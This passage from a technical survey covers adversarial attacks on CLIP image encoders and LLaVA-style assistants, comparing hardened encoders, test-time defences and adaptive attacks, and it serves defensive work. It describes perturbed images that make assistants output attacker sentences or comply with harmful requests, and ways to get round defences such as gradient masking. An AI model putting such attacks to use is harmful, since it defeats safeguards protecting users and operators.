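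Some accuracy losses remain even compared with OpenAI's older model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, ΔCLIP scores 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's encoder at the same image size. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP recovers part of the clean accuracy but drops to 5.0% under attack, which is below chance. TRAG scores 22.8% on clean EuroSAT images, compared with 43.7% for the CLIP model it started from. So the narrowness of ImageNet can't be the only reason hardened encoders fail on satellite images. Perhaps classifying these small images depends on fine texture, which a hardened encoder learns to ignore.

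### Compute costs

Fine-tuning takes little compute. In the TRAG comparison, training ViT-B/32 took between three and seven and a half hours, in a project that mainly used two consumer graphics cards. These times exclude preparation, which takes about six minutes for TRAG. QT-AFT also needs a caption for every training picture, and writing over a million captions with a language model may take much longer.

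Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE takes about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training for the larger ViT-L/14. FARE makes two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, with ten attack steps and one update per picture in each pass, for a total of about 28 million steps. CLIP's training made 32 passes over 400 million pictures, or 12.8 billion steps.

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Few companies could repeat that, so product teams would normally start from published weights.

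### Choosing an encoder

Hardening makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs the ordinary mistakes it adds. Let q be the share of the product's pictures that someone attacks, and w the cost of a mistake on an attacked picture relative to an ordinary one. If hardening loses h points of clean accuracy and gains g points under attack, it pays when

w · q · g > (1 − q) · h

FARE at 4/255 loses 12.0 points of accuracy on clean pictures (h) and gains 32.4 points on attacked ones (g). If all mistakes are equally harmful, more than 27% of pictures would have to be attacks for the hardened encoder to do less harm overall. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as harmful, about one attack in 270 pictures is enough. A photo album therefore has little use for a hardened encoder, while an upload filter that people try to defeat may need one.

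The team should measure h and g on its own images and class names, under an attack with the budget it expects to face. If the hardened encoder's accuracy is close to chance, as on EuroSAT and PCAM, the team should reject that encoder regardless of the formula's result.

If a product can run a ViT-H/14 and the team can adapt the rest of the product to a new embedding, ΔCLIP is the best starting point. If other components already rely on CLIP's embeddings, FARE is the safer choice because its loss keeps the new embeddings close to the originals in both direction and length. For zero-shot classification with a smaller encoder, a team that can do its own fine-tuning should add a penalty to TeCoA's loss for moving away from the original model, as TRAG does. TeCoA alone is reasonable only if the product's classes and images closely resemble those used in training.

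The perturbation budget used in training should match the largest image change the team wants the encoder to resist. Training at 1/255 reduces clean accuracy the least but gives almost no protection at 4/255. In the classification tests described here, none of these encoders showed useful robustness at 16/255, the budget used in most attacks on commercial assistants.

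## Putting a robust encoder into a product

A hardened encoder keeps its embeddings fairly stable when someone alters a picture slightly, but the rest of the product was trained to work with the original encoder. A team can replace only the encoder, retrain the parts that use its output, or train the whole system on attacked pictures. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

### Swapping the encoder and changing nothing else

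Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in both assistants with versions hardened by TeCoA, which trains against class names, or by FARE, which holds embeddings near their original positions. They left the connecting layers and language models alone. They then attacked each complete assistant at 4/255, using gradients through the whole system, on 500 pictures per dataset. The table gives caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

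| Assistant and encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA, TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA, FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA, TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| LLaVA, FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |
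| OpenFlamingo, CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA (4/255) | 66.9 | 21.6 | 44.8% | 21.3% |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE (4/255) | 74.1 | 22.8 | 46.1% | 21.0% |

Some of the encoder's robustness carries over to the product. Under attack at 4/255, with the FARE encoder trained at the same budget, LLaVA kept 40% of its caption score and 45% of its question-answering accuracy, and OpenFlamingo kept 31% and 46%. The encoder alone kept 53% of its average zero-shot accuracy. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but a team can't infer its product's robustness from the encoder's score.

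TeCoA and FARE differ more clearly on clean pictures than on attacked ones. When both are trained at 4/255, their accuracy on questions about attacked pictures is about a point apart, which could be chance with 500 pictures. Reading is the task that suffers most. On TextVQA, which asks about words in pictures, LLaVA's clean accuracy fell from 37.1% with CLIP to 27.6% with FARE and 20.7% with TeCoA. A product that reads receipts would lose about a quarter of its right answers with FARE even without an attack.

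Hardened encoders also make LLaVA worse at detecting objects in pictures. The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a named object is present. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP. With encoders trained at 2/255, it scored 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, and with those trained at 4/255, it scored 76.3 and 72.2. Researchers usually describe such a drop as more hallucination, but F1 also falls when the model overlooks real objects, so a team should count invented and overlooked objects separately. On science questions with pictures, the loss was small, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE.

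### The 150 targeted attempts

Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP succeeded in all 150 attempts at each budget, 2/255 and 4/255. Against the four hardened encoders, it never succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded 5 times against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255, 3 times against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and never against the two encoders trained at 4/255. Where the attack failed in all 150 attempts, its true success rate at that budget is probably below 2%.

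As in classification, the protection fades beyond the training budget. *Double Visual Defense* repeated the test with the same six sentences, ten pictures for each and 5,000 steps. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of attempts against LLaVA with FARE and 27% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

Results for attacks at 8/255 conflict. *Double Visual Defense* reported that one of 60 attacks on FARE succeeded, while Malik and colleagues found that attacks largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps instead of 5,000, and their FARE encoder used images 336 pixels wide instead of 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change. Either difference could explain the conflict. A team should assume that these attacks largely succeed until it has run the longer attack itself.

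The lower attack success rate against TeCoA at 16/255 isn't clearly a point in its favour, because an assistant that describes the wrong scene counts as safe if it doesn't write the attacker's sentence. At 4/255, no attack on a hardened encoder succeeded, but *Double Visual Defense* also scored the assistants' captions. They averaged 65 with TeCoA, 80 with FARE and 121 with ΔCLIP, the paper's own encoder, which was trained on attacked pictures from the start.

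Schlarmann and colleagues also tested pictures designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the picture was clean and 24 when the attack altered it by up to 16/255. With FARE, the figures were 13 and 15. FARE thus prevented most of the additional compliance caused by the attack, but did not reduce compliance when the picture was clean. When the attack could alter the picture by up to 64/255, LLaVA with FARE complied with 23 requests. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

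### Why embeddings that drift lose quality

After a robust encoder replaces the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA's connecting layer still applies the conversion it learned for the original vectors. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, an embedding that differs from the original by Δ changes the output by AΔ, and the language model receives an input it was not trained on.

Suppose the connecting layer in the toy example outputs a − b and a + b, which are 0.7 and 1.1 for the original embedding. TeCoA's loss allows hardening to make the embedding ten times as long. The layer would then output 7 and 11, and no zero-shot test would detect the change.

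Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connecting layer could fix changes in vector length. Retraining can't separate similar classes that the encoder has merged, such as the two cat breeds in the previous section, because no later layer can tell identical vectors apart. FARE limits both problems, so it suits replacing the encoder without retraining the connecting layer.

A plain swap also requires the product to use the exact encoder that FARE imitates. Makers of newer assistants often fine-tune the encoder along with the rest of the model, and the published FARE weights would then be a poor match. For these products, Schlarmann and colleagues propose running FARE on the finished assistant's encoder.

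### Dual adversarial fine-tuning

A method from July 2026 tries to get more out of the swap. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* introduces DAFT, which adds captions to FARE's loss:

L = max( cos(z, wrong caption) − cos(z, right caption) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

In the cosines, z is the embedding of the attacked picture. The first term pushes this embedding to be closer to the picture's own caption than to a wrong one, by a margin of at least 0.2. The second term comes from FARE.

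The choice of wrong caption is critical. Suppose the attacked picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption. A wrong caption with a similarity of 0.05 gives 0.05 − 0.30 + 0.2 = −0.05, so the first term is zero and provides no training signal. A wrong caption with a similarity of 0.25 gives 0.15, which does provide one. DAFT uses the most similar wrong caption in each batch of 64. Using the least similar one instead reduced average zero-shot accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 38.9% to 0.2%.

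They trained DAFT and FARE on the same COCO pictures at 4/255 and put both encoders into LLaVA. These are averages over two caption datasets and four question datasets:

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions at 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

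Under attack, DAFT scores about two points higher than FARE on captioning and one point higher on question answering, but it scores lower by about as much on clean images. It did better under attack on five of the six datasets, so the gain is probably real, but it is too small to decide a purchase. Better loss functions alone seem unlikely to improve these results much.

### Retraining the parts around the encoder

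Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. Encoders trained on attacked images throughout their main training can become more robust, but their embedding space differs from CLIP's, so the connecting layer and the language model must be trained to use it.

Training an assistant is expensive, so Malik and colleagues first run a cheap test to predict which encoders will work. They freeze the candidate encoder φ and train a single matrix W to map its output onto CLIP's embeddings, by lowering

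1 − cos( φ_CLIP(x), W φ(x) )

The mapped embeddings then work with CLIP's text encoder, so the candidate can act as a zero-shot classifier. Its accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 is used as the prediction. Two large encoders from the AdvXL project, trained on adversarially perturbed web images with captions, did well. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet labels did badly.

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA with a range of encoders. The attacked scores come from their strongest attack, at 8/255, which first tries several reference answers and then attacks the surviving pictures again at higher numerical precision:

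| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

As the test predicted, the ImageNet-only encoder made the worst assistant of the hardened group. But only three hardened encoders went through both the test and the full training, and the two that passed were far larger and trained on far more data than the third, so almost any test would have picked them. The test is still worth running because it requires so few resources.

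Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28 points on captioning and 11.7 points on question answering, and its clean scores are also better. It has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain the gain. The comparison doesn't show how much retraining the assistant contributes, because Malik and colleagues call FARE a plug-and-play baseline but also say that the table compares encoders under LLaVA's standard training. If they swapped FARE in without retraining the assistant, some of the gain may come from retraining; otherwise, it all comes from the better encoder. The ImageNet-only encoder's poor result shows at least that retraining can't make up for a poorly chosen encoder.

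Extra training on ImageNet labels also hurts performance. AdvXL-H had this extra stage after its main training, while AdvXLCLIP-H did not. LLaVA answered 42.3% of clean TextVQA questions correctly with AdvXLCLIP-H and 21.0% with AdvXL-H. Its scores on captions for attacked images were 44 and 33, respectively. A team should therefore look for weights saved before any specialised training for classification.

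### Training the whole assistant on attacked pictures

The most thorough procedure is to train the assistant itself adversarially. Malik and colleagues did this in LLaVA's second training stage, with three attack steps at 4/255, and kept the encoder frozen.

With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the result was worse than no defence. Besides the collapse in clean captions described earlier, clean accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under a single attack at 4/255, the caption score also dropped from 9.6 to 3.3 and accuracy on questions from 14.0% to 8.4%. *Double Visual Defense* reports that the same attempt led to "a completely crashed model". This probably happens because an attacked CLIP encoder passes on vectors with little usable information about the picture. The later parts can then lower their loss only by relying less on the picture, which also harms clean answers.

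With AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder provided most of the protection, and the same training added a little more. Under the strongest attack, the training raised the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, it lowered the captioning score from 96.1 to 92.1 and question-answering accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

The two studies disagree about whether the encoder should keep learning at this stage. When Malik and colleagues updated it, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. *Double Visual Defense* updated its encoder at a twentieth of the normal learning rate and trained against attacks at 8/255. VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of the same strength rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while the clean COCO caption score fell from 120.1 to 108.6. The low learning rate may have preserved the encoder's robustness, but neither study varied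 it, so freezing the encoder is the safer default.

Adversarially training the whole system matters most for targeted attacks with large perturbation budgets. At 16/255, LLaVA with the robust encoder ΔCLIP and ordinary training often output the attacker's sentence, so the encoder alone wasn't enough. After adversarial training at 8/255, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time. That training took about a day and a half on 32 workstation graphics cards, which many product teams could afford.

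A team that already plans to train its assistant should start from an encoder like AdvXLCLIP-L or ΔCLIP instead of swapping in FARE. If it expects targeted attacks with perturbations well above 4/255, it should also use adversarial training.

### Classifiers and ordinary fine-tuning

Developers of classifiers often continue training the encoder on their own labelled images. Evidence on whether robustness survives this is mixed. In the experiments by Nern, Georgi and colleagues described earlier, full fine-tuning nearly eliminated the robustness of one hardened encoder and more than doubled that of another.

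*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests one reason why results vary. It attacks models repeatedly during fine-tuning and finds that robustness first rises with accuracy, then peaks and declines. The two opposite results could come from opposite sides of such a peak, though nobody has checked this. Methods that adjust the attention layers gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than full fine-tuning or training only the final layer. A team should save the model at intervals, attack each saved version and keep the one with the best balance, which may not be the last.

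A team can also add robustness during fine-tuning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers built from public ResNet18 encoders in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. The attacker uses the public encoder to prepare a single perturbation for all pictures, as AdvEncoder does. They first showed that simpler measures fail. When they froze the encoder and trained only the classifier on attacked pictures, attacks still changed more than half of the answers on average. Pruning began to help slightly only after they had removed 60% of the weights, which lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points.

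Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first trains the whole classifier on attacked pictures, with a learning rate for the encoder 50 times lower than for the new classification layer. It also tries to preserve which pictures lie close together. Let w_ij be the closeness of picture j to picture i, as a share of the closeness of all the other pictures in the batch to i, and w′_ij the same share for the attacked versions. The penalty is

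Σ_ij [ w_ij log( w_ij / w′_ij ) + (1 − w_ij) log( (1 − w_ij) / (1 − w′_ij) ) ]

It is zero when the attack leaves the shares alone. If an attack lowers one share from 0.5 to 0.2, that pair adds 0.22.

The second stage recovers clean accuracy. The program disturbs the weights of one layer at a time and records how much the loss on attacked pictures rises. It then freezes all but the 20% of layers that matter least to robustness and trains those on clean pictures.

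On STL-10, using an encoder trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, Gen-AF reached 68.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack at 10/255. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, reached 50.8% and 50.7%, and training on PGD examples alone reached 22.2% and 19.0%.

These figures apply only to perturbations made in advance. TRADES lost almost nothing under AdvEncoder, which suggests that the attack is weak against any model trained on adversarial examples. Gen-AF's published algorithm creates its adversarial images once, before training, so training never includes attacks on the updated weights. The main experiments don't attack the finished classifier through its own gradients. Gen-AF may stop an attacker who has only the public encoder, but a team can't assume that it stops one who obtains the product's weights.

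On a dataset of animals, Gen-AF reached 90.8% clean accuracy, while standard training with the same encoder reached 60.0%. Adversarial training rarely improves clean accuracy this much, so the standard models probably needed more training.

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a separate network to process each image before it reaches the encoder. This suits teams that lack the resources to fine-tune a large model. No study yet lets a team predict how its own fine-tuning will affect robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026), from November, reports that a comprehensive evaluation across attacks and datasets is still missing.

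### Signs that the step went wrong

The attack success rate can fall even as the product gets worse. In one Gen-AF trial, raising the encoder's learning rate tenfold cut clean accuracy from 77.8% to 56.1%, but the share of answers changed by the attack also fell, from 12.7% to 11.9%. Every test should therefore report the clean and attacked scores together.

| What went wrong | How it shows in tests | How to confirm it |
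|---|---|---|
| Embeddings drifted during hardening | The product's clean score drops right after the swap, though the encoder alone still classifies well | Compare the length and direction of old and new vectors at the layer the product uses |
| The product relies too little on the picture | Few targeted attacks succeed, but the answers are poor | Score the product with a plain grey picture |
| The encoder lost fine detail | Questions about text and small objects fail first | Score these questions separately |
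| The team trained an ordinary encoder's assistant on attacks | Clean and attacked scores both fall | Repeat the training with a hardened encoder |
| Later training eroded the encoder's robustness | The clean score rises and the attacked score falls | Attack the encoder alone, before and after |
| The encoder's learning rate was too high | Clean accuracy falls sharply, sometimes close to chance | Repeat a short run at a tenth of the rate |
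| The training examples were too easy | The training loss soon reaches zero, but robustness stays near zero | Use stronger attacks or more similar wrong captions |
| The training budget was too small | Attacks fail at 4/255 and succeed at 16/255 | Test at the largest change an attacker could get away with |
| The product resists only old attacks | Pictures prepared on the public encoder fail, but new ones succeed | Run a white-box attack on the finished product |

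A low clean score in the finished product could come from the hardening, the swap or the retraining. If the team runs the same tests on clean and attacked inputs after each step, it can see which step caused the loss and redo only that one.

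## Defences applied when the model is run

Hardening an encoder takes training, lowers its accuracy on clean images and may force a team to retrain everything that uses its embeddings. A test-time defence avoids most of this because it processes each image as it arrives and changes the pretrained weights little or not at all. A team can therefore add it to an existing product and remove it later. The published results often look better than those of hardened encoders, but most come from tests that assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

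### Averaging, prompts and counterattacks

Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) classifies several altered copies of a picture and averages the results. A common version uses nine copies: the mirror image, four crops and the mirror images of those crops. An attack's changes are fitted to exact pixel positions, so cropping or flipping the picture often makes the attack less effective.

R-TPT also makes altered copies of each picture, but it adapts the class sentences (the prompts) to that picture. For every copy, it computes the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 at 50% each and 0.33 at 90% and 10%. R-TPT adjusts some of the numbers that represent the prompt's words to lower the entropy, then combines the copies' answers, giving more weight to the copies it rates as reliable. It starts again for the next picture. Lowering the entropy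 makes the model more confident in an answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, so R-TPT's accuracy depends heavily on the combining step.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attack the attacked picture. Their method, test-time counterattack or TTC, works like this:

1. Add weak random noise n, at most 4/255, and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length: τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
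2. If τ is at least 0.2, classify the noisy picture and stop.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from its present position, while keeping every pixel within 4/255 of the picture received.
4. Average the noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, add the average to the picture and classify it.

The method relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. They argue that weak random noise hardly moves the embedding of an image attacked with PGD, but moves that of a clean image more. The counterattack doesn't need the correct class. It only moves the image away from the falsely stable point, which is meant to let the image's real content determine the prediction.

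TTC needs more steps against stronger attacks, and the defender doesn't know how strong the attack is. On clean ImageNet images, CLIP's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with the five steps used against attacks at 4/255. Xing and colleagues advise no more than three steps when the attack is unknown.

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, propose a defence called MAC. It runs counterattacks on the image and on a randomly altered copy, and scales each counterattack by how much additional random alterations move the embedding. It then averages the class scores.

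### Purification and detection

Purification tries to remove the adversarial change before classification. One approach uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean the picture. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as time-consuming for every image. CLIPure cleans the image's embedding instead.

AOM, another method that works on embeddings, averages the embeddings of several noisy copies into an "anchor" and moves the picture's embedding e towards it and beyond:

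e_new = e + α · (anchor − e)

In the toy example, the attacked picture has the embedding (0.5, 0.6). If the anchor were (0.7, 0.4), then α = 2 would give (0.9, 0.2), the embedding before the attack. *ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026) adds a way to choose the noise for each picture. It measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise (d_low) and stronger noise (d_high), then computes r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low. The noise for the anchor has a standard deviation of (0.03 + 0.042r) times the brightness range, which is about 18 brightness levels when r = 1.

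Correcting a clean picture can spoil it, so many of these methods include a detector. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that TTC's warning sign reverses as the noise grows. Attacked pictures move slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise, which makes strong noise the better test. Using this test to switch TTC on only for suspicious pictures raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy over eight datasets from 65.7% to 71.4%, and the same switch raised R-TPT's average from 68.8% to 73.2%. The difference between clean and attacked pictures largely disappears in hardened encoders, so this detector suits only ordinary ones.

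In *Backdoor as Probe* (BaP), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a detector to one layer of the model. They record t, a direction in which attacks typically shift the layer's inputs, and choose an output direction y that clean pictures rarely use. They then add y tᵀ / ‖t‖² to the layer's weights, without any training. This edit adds y to the output when the input contains t, and almost nothing when it doesn't. BaP treats a picture as suspicious if the layer responds strongly along y, and repairs it with two steps like TTC's and one step back towards typical clean values.

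These detectors are accurate enough to trigger a mild repair, but not to block uploads. ReACT-CLIP's detector correctly passed 95.4% of clean pictures and caught 93.2% of attacks at 1/255, counting only pictures that CLIP classifies correctly. At those rates, if one upload in 1,000 is an attack, 10,000 uploads would produce about nine correct alarms and 460 false ones.

### Results against an attacker who ignores the defence

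Xing and colleagues give their attacker full access to the deployed model's weights and gradients, "but not to the test-time operations made by the end user". The attacker therefore prepares images against plain CLIP, and the defence processes them afterwards. *ReACT-CLIP* uses the same setting and reports that several earlier defences use it too.

Wang and colleagues compared defences on 16 datasets using CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ten steps of PGD at 1/255. They measured the time per picture on one consumer graphics card:

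| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms |
| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 5.4 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 34.2 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176.3 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 ms if clean, 57.4 ms if attacked |

R-TPT takes about 52 times as long to run as plain CLIP, and TTC about ten times as long. Kim and Um measured quite different ratios on a data-centre card, with CLIP taking 0.06 seconds, TTC 0.08, MAC 0.14 and R-TPT 6.73. TTC and MAC can process many pictures at once and R-TPT can't, which helps explain why R-TPT is so much slower. ReACT-CLIP runs the encoder 14 times per picture but computes no gradients. A team should time a defence on its own hardware, at its own batch size.

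Xing and colleagues compared TTC, a test-time defence, with hardened encoders under unequal attacks. The attack on FARE, a hardened encoder, used FARE's own weights, while the attack on TTC left out the counterattack. At 1/255, TTC scored 39.2% under attack and 59.8% on clean pictures, while FARE scored 20.0% and 51.0%. TTC can also run on top of a hardened encoder. When the attack again left out the counterattack, adding TTC raised FARE's accuracy under attack to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%.

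Published accuracy figures for the same defence vary widely. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, TTC's average accuracy is 23.6% in *ReACT-CLIP*, 8.4% in Kim and Um's test, and between 0% and 0.6% for each of the four groups of datasets in *Backdoor as Probe*. The tests differ in encoder, datasets and attack settings, and probably in the number of counterattack steps, so a buyer can't rely on any one of these figures.

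### Larger changes to the picture

*ReACT-CLIP* also compares defences at larger attack budgets, using ten-step PGD on 12 datasets. Like R-TPT, SS-TPT adapts prompts, and Defend-CLIP adds a detector to AOM.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| SS-TPT | 63.3% | 55.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
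| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

The older defences apply a correction of roughly fixed strength, which is too weak for large changes. ReACT-CLIP adjusts its correction, and its accuracy stays steady as attacks get stronger. Its accuracy rises between 1/255 and 4/255 because the detector misses more of the weak attacks than of the strong ones.

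That steadiness is a reason for caution, because a budget of 16/255 also permits every change allowed at 1/255. ReACT-CLIP's true accuracy at 16/255 therefore can't exceed the 58.5% it scored at 1/255, even against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. On nine of the datasets, a 100-step attack at 16/255 left it with 64.3%, almost its clean accuracy of 64.6%. An attack that does so little harm at such a large budget is optimising the wrong objective.

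AOM classifies pictures attacked at 1/255 more accurately than clean ones. The likely cause is the scoring problem described earlier, in which reversing the attack can reveal the true label. *ReACT-CLIP* attacks only pictures that plain CLIP classifies correctly, which seems to remove most but not all of this effect. Without that precaution, the correction used by AOM and Defend-CLIP could reach 85.3% accuracy under attack with a model whose clean accuracy was 66.5%.

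Accuracy was also higher under attack than on clean pictures in other tests. On aircraft types, BaP scored 20.7% on clean pictures and 22.4% under attack, and MAC with a larger encoder scored 28.0% and 31.3%. Kim and Um take MAC's result as a sign of exceptional robustness, but the scoring problem is a more likely explanation.

### Attacks built for the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence. If D(x) is the picture after the defence has altered it, the attacker raises the loss for f(D(x)) instead of f(x), while keeping x within the budget. For TTC, D contains an optimisation of its own, which Xing and colleagues suggest approximating with a single step. They describe this attack but give no results for it, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks have got around test-time defences for ordinary classifiers.

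Kim and Um attacked MAC this way, and Wang and colleagues attacked part of BaP:

| Defence and test | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| MAC, ten datasets, 4/255, 100 steps | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| BaP, ImageNet, 1/255, 10 steps | 39.6% | 27.2% |

MAC scored 47.4% under AutoAttack but lost about three fifths of its accuracy under attack when the attack took the defence into account. A good result under a strong standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attack ignores the defence. Deng and colleagues report that FPT-Noise raises accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 0.07% to 56.9%. A buyer would need to know whether that attack took the defence into account.

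Stronger adaptive attacks could lower both figures in the last column further. The attack on MAC ran the full defence to compute each answer but computed the gradient as if the defence did nothing. The attack on BaP raised the edited model's loss and tried to avoid triggering the detector, but it ignored the repair step. Its success also varied with the weight it gave to the detector. BaP kept 34.0% accuracy with a weight of 0.01, 27.2% with 0.1 and 34.7% with 1, and Wang and colleagues tried no weights in between.

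Under the adaptive attack on MAC, R-TPT kept 36.2% accuracy and TTC kept 2.4%. These figures can't be used to rank the three defences, because the attack targeted only MAC. Anyone considering TTC, R-TPT or CLIPure should ask for its accuracy before and after an attack designed for that method.

MAC's accuracy under attack, 17.5%, is close to the 17.9% FARE achieved at 4/255 on an encoder of the same size in the TRAG comparison, and MAC's clean accuracy is higher, at 58.7% against 47.7%. However, the datasets differ, and the attack on FARE used exact gradients while the attack on MAC used approximate ones. MAC would be a serious alternative to hardening if its 17.5% held up under better attacks.

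### How randomness and missing gradients hide a weakness

Suppose a defence for the toy classifier rounds every brightness down to an even number. The original picture (109, 102) becomes (108, 102), with the embedding (0.8, 0.2), and the answer is still "cat". The adversarial picture from the first section, (105, 106), becomes (104, 106), with the embedding (0.4, 0.6), and the answer is "dog", so the defence does not stop this attack. The model still looks robust when tested with PGD, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD does not move from its starting point.

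An attacker can find that picture by omitting the rounding when computing the gradient and restoring it when checking the answer. This method comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who warned in a 2018 paper that hidden gradients give "a false sense of security". Kim and Um used it on MAC.

TTC's threshold also gives no useful gradient, but an attacker can get around it by optimizing for images whose embeddings stay sensitive to noise, as well as fooling the model. If this sensitivity, τ, stays above 0.2, TTC only adds random noise. In Xing and colleagues' test, random noise of that strength left CLIP with only 3.9% accuracy under attacks of size 1/255.

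Randomness makes the gradient unreliable but doesn't remove it. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.1 on average, and the defence's random choices add noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one run, the attacker has a 54% chance of picking the right direction to change that pixel. Averaging 400 runs cuts the noise to 0.05 and raises the chance to 98%. The attack now takes 400 times as much computation, but the model still has the same weakness.

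Random transformations can also provide some real protection, because a single picture has to fool the model under many of them. How much they help depends on whether such a picture exists within the attack's budget, which can't be determined using an attack that ignores the transformations. In MAC, nearly all the protection comes from slightly rotating, shifting and scaling the picture. Without these alterations, MAC's accuracy under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

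Randomness also helps a user who can try again. If an adversarial picture gets past a randomised defence 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten uploads succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

### Random transformations for assistants

In their study of multimodal assistants, Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to images before passing them to an ordinary LLaVA model. They report that performance under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of assistants built on hardened encoders, with little loss on clean images. This fits their earlier finding that the attack mainly disrupts the image encoder.

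The paper calls this a black-box setting, although the attacker has the assistant's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of the transformations. The result is encouraging for a team facing ready-made attacks on public assistants, but it doesn't show how the assistant would do against someone who includes random transformations in the attack.

Some attackers already do this. M-Attack, for example, uses random crops. Wang and colleagues tested defences on LLaVA's captions for 100 pictures with changes of up to 16/255. On a scale where the undefended model scored 100 on clean pictures, M-Attack reduced the score to 21.1. BaP raised it to 24.6 and TTC to 23.8. Against FOA-Attack, BaP raised the score from 19.1 to 23.6. Neither defence recovered much of the lost score, even though the attacks weren't designed to beat them. TTC also lowered the score on clean pictures to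 84.4.

### When attackers really cannot see the defence

Defenders reply that the weaker attacker is often more realistic. *ReACT-CLIP* argues that people who attack deployed products may have the open-source model without knowing what the operator does to each picture. This is a fair point about attacks prepared in bulk. Someone who posts altered pictures online to disrupt any system that uses CLIP has no particular defence in mind and never sees the results. A test-time defence may stop many of those pictures while reducing clean accuracy less than hardening does.

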